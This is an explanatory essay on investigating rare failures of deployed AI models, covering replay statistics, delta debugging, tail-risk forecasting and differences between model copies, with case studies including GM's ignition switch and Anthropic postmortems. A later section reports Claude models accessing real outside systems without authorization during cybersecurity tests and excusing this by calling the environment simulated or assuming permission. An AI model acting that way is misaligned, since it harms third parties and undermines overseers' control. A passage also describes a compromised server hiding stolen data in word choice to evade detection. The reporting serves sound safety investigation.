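Here z(i) and T are the score and the temperature, as before, and g(i) is the random number for token i. With the right distribution for g, this method gives exactly the same probabilities as the earlier sampling formula. The seed fixes every g(i), so anyone who has it can work out which token should have been chosen.

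In the dosing case, with T at 1, "5" is chosen only if its random number exceeds that of "0" by more than 11.5, which happens about once in 100,000 draws. If investigators recompute the numbers and find that this happened, the software worked as built, and the fault lies in a model that gives an overdose a 1 in 100,000 chance. If they find instead that "0" should have been chosen by a wide margin, chance cannot explain the "5". The copy must have had different weights, settings or software from those in the record, or its hardware made an error. A single pass can distinguish these two explanations, which thousands of ordinary replays might fail to do.

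Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues developed this kind of check in *DiFR* (2025) so that customers could find out whether a company was running the model it advertised. A trusted machine reads the recorded prompt and answer in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer again, and measures how far each recorded token's score falls below that of the token that should have been chosen. For two models with 8 billion parameters, about 99% of tokens matched when nothing was wrong. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model that uses experts, the figure ranged from 95% to nearly 100%, depending on how closely the two machines' chips and software matched.

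The researchers then introduced faults on purpose, and the table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from the faulty setup looks worse than a batch from a fault-free one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong random seed | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
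| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate results compressed to 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The fault-free runs in this comparison came from several types of hardware, and the differences between them hid small faults. When the trusted machine had the same chips and software as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change.

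A dose recommendation may be only a few dozen tokens long, too short to reveal a subtle fault. A wrong setting or compressed weights would affect everything the copy produced, so investigators can also run the check on its other answers from the same week. If the fault struck only once, they have just the fatal answer, and a mismatch there means little by itself because mismatches also occur on sound servers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured four models on such servers and found that 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens failed to match, and that 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch.

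The size of the winning token's lead is more informative. In the same measurements, 10% to 40% of tokens failed to match where the top two candidates were almost tied, but fewer than 0.1% did where the winner had the largest lead. A "5" in place of a "0" that should have won easily is therefore strong evidence that something went wrong. The researchers built their method to catch a compromised server that hides stolen data in its choice of words. The method adds up such evidence over many answers. It detected the simpler form of the attack on all four models after a median of 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms, but missed some of the more careful attacks.

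Karvonen's team also tested a method that needs no seed. The server stores a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it answers, and two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly. But the server has to store the fingerprint before anyone knows there will be an investigation, and investigators can't use it to check whether the random draw was done honestly. Both methods require the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them if the developer keeps the weights secret.

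### When the failure does not come back

Suppose investigators replay the fatal request 1,000 times, with a new seed each time, and get the correct dose every time. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

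p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 1,000, p is about 0.3%. If hospitals sent requests like this one 10,000 times a year, that failure rate would mean about 30 overdoses a year.

If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, as in the dosing case, 1,000 replays will show no overdose 99% of the time. To lower the upper limit to 1 in 100,000, investigators would need about 300,000 runs without an overdose. This may well be practical for a short answer, but not for a task that takes the model hours. A result with no overdoses is more useful against an explanation that predicts frequent failures. If the temperature had really been 2, investigators would expect about three overdoses in 1,000 runs and would see none only about 4% of the time.

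The formula assumes that the runs are independent. A thousand runs with the same seed on a fully repeatable server amount to one run. The formula also assumes that the replay includes whatever set off the failure. The Therac-25's engineers tested the machine for a day without typing fast enough to trigger the fault, and a month of the same tests would not have triggered it either. If a passing disturbance in a chip caused the overdose, the failure may never recur in replay, and investigators need other evidence to find a hardware fault.

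### Tools, other agents and a changed world

By the time investigators rerun the request, the hospital may have corrected the protocol page that the assistant fetched, and the overdose will then disappear for a reason unrelated to the model. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that giving the model the stored text and letting it fetch the page again are different experiments. Investigators should start with the stored text, because this tests how the model responds to what it read during the failure. A live run can then show whether the retrieval software still fetches the wrong text. Neither run should be able to send a real order to a pump.

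The software described in *Chronicle* (2026) can replay a failure without calling the model, by supplying the recorded answer at every step. In tests on six recorded failures, each one replayed identically 20 times in a row. Such replays are useful for checking the program around the model, but they don't show whether the model would make the same mistake again. The software can also run chosen steps live and take the rest from the record, which tests only the live steps.

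These choices matter more for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools and sometimes working with other agents. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures by teams of agents working on web tasks in *Repair or Resample?*. When they reran a task from the beginning at temperature 0, the same failure occurred 68% of the time. When they supplied the recorded messages and tool results up to the step where the failure began and ran the rest live, this rose to 81%. The failure recurred in all three of these partial replays in only 52% of cases, compared with 41% for full reruns. In one replay, Wikipedia's server refused a request it had answered in the original run.

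The team also reran 54 tasks that had originally succeeded, three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. An agent that fails about half the time will often fail again in replay, possibly for a different reason, so when a long task fails again, investigators have to check that it is the same failure.

Agreement between replays can also be misleading. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, restored each one five times, and had a fixed program continue from there. The five continuations always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once that was restored too, every replay matched the original. Investigators should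 therefore compare a replay with the original log as well as with other replays. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) likewise recommends reporting how often replayed actions match the recorded ones instead of assuming that they do.

Replays that match the log may still differ in ways it doesn't record. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs by an agent in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and shopping apps. With the original settings, 42 matched the archive in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every step raised this to 68. Most of the additional runs had differed only in printed text, such as the expiry times of login credentials, and the databases had already matched in all but four cases. In one case, two replays passed every check, but when each continued with one of its earlier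 login credentials, the simulated app accepted the credential in one replay and refused it in the other.

### Models that have changed or gone

A hospital that rents the dosing assistant can replay only the parts it controls, such as the retrieval software and the calculator. It depends on the company for the rest, and the company may have updated the model since the death. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers sometimes update models without notice, and they list proving which model version was running as an unsolved problem.

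If the overdose recurs on the new version, that version probably still has the weakness, and the company has to act on it. If it doesn't recur, investigators have learned little about the version that killed the patient. The update may have removed the weakness, or it may have only lowered the probability of an overdose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, and 1,000 replays could not show which.

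Liu and Lu avoided this problem by running the code that the agent, based on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, had already written. They could study the simulated apps without calling the old model, but this method cannot show what the model would have written on a second attempt. Investigators would need the old weights, the old build and, ideally, a machine of the same type to find that out. If the developer has deleted the old weights, nobody can test the model that failed. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a local model repeated its output exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. Shared commercial services do not offer exact repetition, and some current models don't let the user set the temperature.

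## Telling a peculiar input from a flaw in every copy

If the overdose recurs on a fresh copy, a peculiar input has usually triggered a flaw that every copy shares. Investigators then need to find out what range of inputs can trigger the flaw and how often users encounter them. If only one smudged page in one hospital leads to the overdose, replacing that page removes nearly all of the risk, but the developer has to act on all 10,000 copies if any record in a common layout can cause it.

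### Cutting the input down to its trigger

The fatal request may be thousands of words long, and most of them will have nothing to do with the overdose. Delta debugging automatically removes the irrelevant parts. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, tried it on the Mozilla web browser, which had crashed after 95 user actions. The procedure reduced these to three, and cut a web page of 896 lines to the single line that caused the crash. The case study took 139 test runs, or 35 minutes.

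Suppose the fatal request consists of the question "What dose should the nurse give?" and eight lines of information:

1. Age 68, weight 70 kg
2. Hip replacement this morning
3. Takes 5 mg tablets of another opioid at home
4. No allergies
5. Normal kidney function
6. Protocol: .5 mg by injection
7. Pain 8 out of 10
8. Last dose four hours ago

Suppose also that the overdose happens whenever lines 3 and 6 are both present, because the model confuses the two numbers. Investigators don't know this yet. They keep the question in every test and vary the lines.

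The procedure first tests each half of the lines. If one half is enough to cause the overdose, it drops the other half and starts again. If neither is, it divides the lines into smaller groups and tests each group alone, then all the lines except that group. Whenever a smaller set still causes the overdose, the procedure continues from that set.

| Test | Lines kept | Overdose? |
| --- | --- | --- |
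| 1–2 | 1–4, then 5–8 | No |
| 3–6 | Each pair alone: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | No |
| 7 | 3–8 | Yes |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | No |
| 9 | 3–6 | Yes |
| 10–13 | 3, 4, 5 and 6, each alone | No |
| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | No |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | Yes |
| 16 | 3, 6 | Yes |

The procedure stops here because removing either remaining line prevents the overdose. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier draft of the paper, Zeller calls such a result 1-minimal. A 1-minimal input need not be the shortest one that fails, because removing two or more parts at once might leave a shorter input that also fails. To be sure of finding the shortest, investigators would have to test every combination of lines, of which there are 256 for eight lines and about 10^30 for 100.

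Deleting a line can also leave a request that makes no sense. Without the protocol, for example, the model may decline to recommend a dose. Delta debugging treats such a test as unresolved and continues the search. A wrong dose given for some other reason is more misleading. *SEDCoT* (2026), a paper on translating old COBOL programs with language models, warns that a test which distinguishes only "pass" from "fail" ignores why an input fails. If investigators counted every wrong dose as a failure, they might end up with a request that contains no protocol and a model that is only guessing. They should count only the answer "5 mg" as a failure.

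Another version of the procedure starts with one input that fails and one that works, and narrows down the difference between them. Zeller found this version generally more efficient, and in one example it needed only seven tests. It suits a large fleet because other copies will have handled many similar patients correctly.

In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied delta debugging to chatbots that wrongly refuse harmless requests. One model refused to answer "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" The procedure identified "kill" as the trigger, and the model answered when the researchers changed the word to "terminate". They also built new harmless prompts around the trigger phrases they found. Across six models, these prompts drew refusals about 19% more often than those in existing test sets. A trigger found in one input can therefore help investigators find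 other inputs that fail.

### When the same request fails only sometimes

Delta debugging as described above assumes that a request always fails or never does. Suppose instead that the full request leads to an overdose in 30% of runs, and so do lines 3 and 6 together without the rest. A single run of those two lines will give the correct dose 70% of the time, and the procedure will then wrongly treat at least one of the removed lines as necessary for the overdose.

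Repeating each test 20 times and counting even one overdose as a failure nearly eliminates this mistake, but it makes the opposite mistake more likely. If the overdose rate without line 3 is 1%, the chance of at least one overdose in 20 runs is 18%, and the procedure may then discard line 3. Requiring three overdoses in 20 runs is a reasonable compromise. A test with a 30% overdose rate falls short of that threshold about 4% of the time, and a test with a 1% rate reaches it about 0.1% of the time. The 16 tests then take 320 runs.

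This doesn't work for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, because each test would take far too many runs. If investigators have access to the model's scores, they can instead compare the probability of "5" across the shortened requests. They may find no clear boundary between trigger and background, in which case how much of the input to call the trigger is partly a matter of choice. For example, removing line 3 might divide the probability by 100, while removing the patient's age might halve it.

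Changing a line is often more informative than deleting it, because a change can test a particular explanation while keeping the length and layout of the request nearly the same. If investigators change the tablets from 5 mg to 10 mg and the model now recommends an injection of 10 mg, it is almost certainly copying the number from that line. If the overdose disappears when they change ".5 mg" to "0.5 mg", the missing zero helped cause it.

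### Measuring the failure rate around the fatal input

To find out how narrow the trigger is, investigators can write many variations of the fatal request, such as paraphrases, other patients with the same two lines, and other drugs. If q(x) is the probability of an overdose for request x, the local failure rate over m variations is the average

L = (1/m) × [q(x₁) + q(x₂) + … + q(x_m)]

If L is close to zero for paraphrases that preserve the medical content, the failure depends on the exact wording. If L stays high for other patients and drugs, the model has a more general problem with doses written this way.

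The average can hide large differences. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 309 harmful questions and had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each. Rewording a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one model, a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes had about a 1 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, but its worst rewording had a 19% chance. Close variants of the fatal request may likewise be far more dangerous, so investigators should report the highest rates they find as well as the average.

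Measuring small probabilities for hundreds of variations would take too many runs by ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, in which an altered model produces the harmful answer more often and the researchers correct for the alteration afterwards. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, u(y) the probability that the altered model does, and h(y) 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. From k answers by the altered model,

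q ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/u(yᵢ)

Suppose the original dosing model answers "5 mg" once in 100,000 runs and the altered one does so once in 10. Each overdose from the altered model then counts as 1/10,000 of an overdose. A thousand runs of the altered model will produce about 100 overdoses, while the same number from the original would probably produce none. The estimate of the original's overdose rate is therefore (100 × 1/10,000)/1,000, or 1 in 100,000.

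The researchers altered their models' internal calculations by adding a pattern associated with harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 runs. The method requires the model's weights and a judge, which in this case was another language model. The judge has to recognize harmful answers, which is harder than recognizing an overdose of a known drug.

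### How often users meet the trigger

The danger to the fleet also depends on how common the trigger is. Suppose investigators have two possible triggers, a protocol page with a rare kind of scanning damage and a common way of laying out patient records. With either of them present, the model recommends an overdose once in 1,000 runs. Over the next 100 million recommendations, the results are very different:

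| | Damaged page | Record layout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of an overdose when the trigger is present | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Requests that contain the trigger | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Number of such requests | 10 | 10,000 |
| Expected overdoses | 0.01 | 10 |

Replaying the fatal request gives the same failure rate in both cases, so investigators can't distinguish them by replay alone. They have to count how often the trigger appears in requests the fleet has already handled. If the layout was just as common during the first 100 million recommendations, there should have been about ten overdoses by now, and investigators should look for others that nurses or pharmacists caught in time.

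The search has to cover variations of the trigger as well as the exact words, which takes a lot of computation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an idea of the scale. The company wanted to know how often its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and done harm there. An automatic filter searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model then reviewed the 9.2 million it picked out. The review found four incidents and no others as severe. A narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four.

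### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The logs may contain only a few requests with the trigger, or none that failed apart from the fatal one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast the worst request in a large deployment from a much smaller sample. They measure the probability p of the unwanted behaviour for each sampled request, even if the behaviour never actually occurs, and convert it to a score

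s = −ln(−ln p)

Statistical theory suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of requests above a score falls in a straight line:

ln(share above s) ≈ a × s + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. The worst of n requests should have a score that about 1 in n requests exceeds, so they set the share to 1/n and solve for s:

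s(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting s(n) back to a probability gives the forecast, in which each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has an overdose probability of 1 in 10⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 1 in 10⁴. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is 2/3. The forecast is about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

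The team tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over all the sample sizes they tried, this fell to 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The largest deployments tested were at most 1,000 times the size of the sample. Their requests came from the same source as the sample, so the tests don't show how well a forecast holds when the mix of requests changes.

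The sample also has to exclude the request that failed catastrophically. Investigators know about that request because it failed, and the method relies on only ten scores, so including it would make the forecast too pessimistic.

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, because sampling every possible wording would have taken too much compute. Angell and colleagues present their method as a solution to this problem. Using 30% of their 7,725 reworded questions, they accurately predicted the worst risk among the other 70%. This was an easy test, though, because the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, and the random split put rewordings of the same question in both.

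For even rarer failures, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested ways to estimate how often a random input makes a very small model choose a particular token, at probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for inputs causing the failure often found none and returned an estimate of zero, so a zero may mean only that the search failed. A method that recombines the model's internal calculations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, just as nine steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each make up 1 in a billion. It was often more accurate, but the overestimating method did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. After a death, a somewhat high estimate is safer than a low one.

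### How Anthropic separated the setting from the model

The four incidents in Anthropic's assessment raised a similar question about trigger and weakness. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, covered the first three incidents. At that stage the company considered these closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that what they saw was simulated.

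In September the company withdrew this explanation. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The false instruction and the open connection were part of the setting, but a tendency to explain away warnings is a disposition that every copy of the model would share.

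For the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the transcript on its own. These copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the model in the incident had clearly said so in its written reasoning for about 1%. The model could evidently recognize the signs, but the separate copies saw each piece without the earlier context, which included the instruction that there was no internet access. Some of the gap may therefore reflect ordinary trust in the instructions. Repeating the test with that instruction included would help separate trust from bias.

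Investigators got better evidence by editing transcripts. They went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, added signs that the outside system was real, and ran the model from there. The share of runs in which it wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time either way. If the model had acted because of its written belief that this was a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed what it did. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every run, and even then the model looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. So the setting also mattered, but the model needed near certainty that the system was real before it consistently stopped.

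The same technique gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7. That model had written that its target was real but assumed it had permission. Adding more evidence that the target was real made almost no difference, and the model still acted against it in about two-thirds of runs. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The two models did similar harm for different reasons, and investigators could not have identified those reasons from the outcome.

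In another incident, a research model stopped on its own after recognizing the name of a real company. When investigators reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. A single transcript can therefore make a model look more careful than it usually is or, if it records a failure, more dangerous.

The strongest evidence for a disposition came from testing different models in the same setting. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 always held back. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Since the models faced the same kind of situation, the difference must lie largely in the models. The percentages are less reliable as forecasts, because the software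 running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that called the situation simulated was right. The ranking also depends on the setting, since Opus 5 almost never held back at a decision point from the research model's transcript.

Anthropic was investigating its own models, but it also gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results, and had most confidence in comparisons between conditions, where a classifier's errors matter less. These comparisons support the conclusion that Mythos 5 tended to carry on despite warnings. They don't show that this tendency would have done harm without the configuration error, and Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been isolated from the internet.

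Investigators of the overdose could make the same comparison by giving the fatal record to other models and to earlier versions of the assistant. If all of them recommend 5 mg, the record would probably mislead any current model. If only the hospital's version does, its developer has a specific flaw to correct.

### Evidence from the model's internals and its training

Interpretability tools try to identify what a model's internal calculations represent. After an overdose, they might show that the "5" in the answer depended on the line about tablets, or that the model's internal calculations represented the dose as unusual before it recommended it. Such findings could suggest which edits to try next, and might reveal something that the model's written reasoning omits.

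Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in its reasoning, the description indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence because such a tool can produce false descriptions. It also pointed out that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just summarize the text the model was writing, which did argue for continuing.

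Changing a model's internal activity and observing the result is a stronger test than only reading that activity, but the change can affect more than the mechanism under study. Zhou and colleagues note that suppressing the internal features linked to refusal makes models refuse fewer harmless requests, but also makes them answer some dangerous ones. If suppressing a feature stopped the overdose, investigators would still have to check that it hadn't done so by making the model worse at reading numbers.

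Training-data attribution is the search for the training examples that produced a behaviour. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes. If training had been rewarding this reasoning, one would expect it to become more common as training went on, but it did not. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that the environment was simulated, which was true in training. These episodes resemble the incident, but that doesn't show they caused it, and Anthropic found no definitive root cause.

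Anthropic also trained another version of Mythos 5, starting from a point midway through its training, with more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits and accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the released model's behaviour. The experiment shows that different training can reduce the tendency, but it doesn't show where the tendency came from. To find the source, a developer would have to remove the suspected examples, train the model again, and see whether the behaviour disappeared. One such run might not be enough, because results vary between training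 runs.

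## Finding what was different about the copy that failed

When investigators replay the case, a fresh copy may instead recommend the correct dose, and the overdose may return only when they restore the failed copy's memory, settings or software. They then have to find which difference caused the overdose and how many of the other 9,999 copies share it. The model's name and version number may not help, because copies that share both can still differ in many ways.

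### A car part that changed but kept its number

General Motors (GM) took years to explain a series of deaths because two different parts had the same number. From 2002 until late 2006, it built the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or the driver's knee could turn the switch out of the "Run" position while the car was moving, which stopped the engine and disabled the airbags. In a settlement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the airbags from deploying.

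A spring-loaded plunger holds the switch in position. GM's specification required a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres (N-cm) to turn the switch, but most of the switches turned with less. In April 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a longer plunger but, against GM's usual practice, kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the old switches from the new ones without opening them.

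GM's staff noticed by 2011 that the airbag failures seemed limited to Cobalts from the 2005 to 2007 model years. GM's *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014), a set of slides for its recall committee, gives the yearly rate of reports that might involve a turned key. It was 19.6 per 100,000 cars for the 2005 model, 7.4 for 2006 and 1.3 for 2007.

In March 2012 GM engineers visited a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault. One of them noticed how easily the key turned in a 2006 Cobalt, so they bought scales for weighing fish from a tackle shop to measure the force. In May they returned with better instruments and examined 44 cars. In most of those from 2003 to 2007, the torque needed to turn the key was below specification, but it rose partway through the 2007 model year. The investigator asked the engineer responsible for the switch what had changed, and he replied that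 nothing relevant had. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), he had also said in 2009 that the switch had not changed, and he later testified that he did not remember approving a change. Other engineers had known of the change, and one had mentioned it in an internal note in March 2007.

The explanation came from a lawsuit over a 2010 death in Georgia. The family's engineer, Mark Hood, had already photographed, X-rayed and dismantled the switch from the crashed car. According to a summary on the news site Slashdot, Hood found the difference only after buying a replacement switch from a GM dealer for $30. The replacement had the same part number but a longer plunger. In April 2013 the family's lawyer showed X-rays of an old and a newer switch to the GM engineer, who still denied knowing of a change. The next day the GM engineer took two switches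 apart himself and saw the difference.

Valukas, who at GM's request had led an inquiry into the delay, told the Senate that the unchanged part number had led to "years of confusion among investigators" (*Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, 2014). In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), the chairman complained that GM never compared two switches in more than seven years of investigations.

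In one such comparison, McSwain Engineering (2014) found that a 2005 switch took 9.24 N-cm of torque to turn, while a new replacement took 17.57 N-cm. The plunger height was 3.68 to 3.95 mm in cars built up to August 2006, and at least 4.77 mm in cars built from March 2007. The measurements therefore also showed roughly when the factory had changed the design, a date missing from GM's records.

The new plunger does not explain the whole pattern. The rate of reports had already fallen by more than half between the 2005 and 2006 models, though GM knew of no change between them. Four of the five 2007 cars with reported airbag failures were apparently built after the changeover. The new design may have reduced the problem without ending it. Gardner Business Media's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn’t Meet Specs* reports that the supplier, Delphi, tested redesigned switches and most turned at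 15 N-cm or less. GM also had to recall newer cars because mechanics might have fitted some of them with old switches as replacements.

A model's name, like the part number, can stay the same after a change because somebody has to remember to update it. Investigators should therefore compare cryptographic hashes of the files that each copy actually loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes.

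### What can differ between copies

Operators compress the same model's weights to different degrees. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes running GLM-5.2 with weights compressed to a 4-bit format, while llm-d, another project for serving models, used an 8-bit version. FriendliAI (2026), which hosts models, lists "multi-LoRA serving" among its techniques, which lets one server apply different add-on weights to different requests. A mistake could apply one hospital's add-on weights to another hospital's request.

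| What can differ | Possible fault in the dosing case | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored memory | A note about another patient | Export the memory, then replay with and without it |
| Long conversation history | The software has dropped or badly summarized an earlier correction | Compare the full conversation with the text the model received |
| Retrieved documents | This hospital's store holds an old protocol | Compare the stored page with those at other hospitals |
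| System instructions | An extra line tells the model to keep answers very short | Compare line by line, then remove one line at a time |
| Add-on weights | The server applied the wrong hospital's file | Hash the file and check which one the server used for this request |
| Compression of the weights | This copy uses a 4-bit version | Hash the loaded weights and compare scores with the official version |
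| Software build | An outdated program picks tokens incorrectly | Compare hashes of the program, its libraries and the compiler's output |
| Routing to a server type | The request went to servers set up for another purpose | Find the server in the routing log and replay on each type |
| Cached computation | The server reused results from another patient's record | Replay with an empty cache and compare the scores |

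Conversation history, retrieved documents and instructions are part of the context, so replaying the recorded input restores them too. They belong in this table because one copy may receive different ones than the other copies do on every request.

Cached computation is easy to overlook. A server stores intermediate results for text the model has already read so it doesn't have to reprocess a long conversation at every turn. If a bug matches these results to the wrong text, the log will contain the right patient's record, but the model's answer will depend partly on another patient's. Replaying the logged text with an empty cache will then give the correct dose. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the cache and the routing configuration in their inventory of evidence, but operators rarely save the cache.

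A small difference in settings can matter as much as a difference in files. Many services restrict the random draw to the most likely tokens, typically those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. In the dosing case, "0" has nearly all the probability, so a copy with this restriction could not draw "5". If a technician had turned the restriction off in one copy, only that copy could make the 1 in 100,000 mistake.

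### Three faults at once

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. At first, the company could not tell these complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. It then investigated and found three separate faults, which it described that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Models | Start and repair | Share of requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
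| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August; main repair from 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting made unlikely tokens likely, such as Thai characters in English answers | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August; 2 September | Not published |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 26 August; 4 to 12 September | Not published |

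The routing fault affected some people far more than others. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", so their next messages were likely to go there too, while other users noticed nothing. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

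All three faults were active in late August, on different models and types of chip, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. At least two of the faults affected Sonnet 4, so repairing one would not have ended the complaints about that model, and engineers could have wrongly concluded that the repair had failed. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, after a routine change in how the company spread requests among its servers. The change had sent many more requests to the wrong servers, but engineers did not immediately connect it to the complaints.

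Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the results were noisy. An invented example shows how noise can hide such a fault. Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 80% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers, the average is

0.992 × 90% + 0.008 × 80% = 89.92%

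On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about one percentage point, so nobody would notice a drop of 0.08 points. Running the same test separately on each type of server would reveal the ten-point gap.

Users' specific examples helped engineers separate the faults. The compiler bug was the hardest to isolate, because whether it appeared depended on the batch size, on unrelated calculations before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers isolated it with a short program that gave wrong results on Google's TPU chips and correct ones on ordinary processors. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, so its part in that model's problems remains unproven, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

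A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a similar problem had been hiding the compiler bug. They removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, and the removal exposed the bug. A similar bug in the dosing assistant could remove "0" from the candidate tokens, which might leave "5" as the most likely token and turn a 1 in 100,000 error into a near certainty.

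### Faults that the developers' own copies did not show

In spring 2026 Anthropic traced another series of complaints to three changes in the software around its models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists them as a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning from some conversations, and a new instruction to keep answers short.

The deletion bug affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it did so again at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Staff had trouble reproducing the bug because of two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only on internal servers. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the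 exact public build.

The instruction had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions to measure each line's effect, using a wider range of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic found that the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the instructions, so testing it alone in an otherwise standard copy might have missed the problem.

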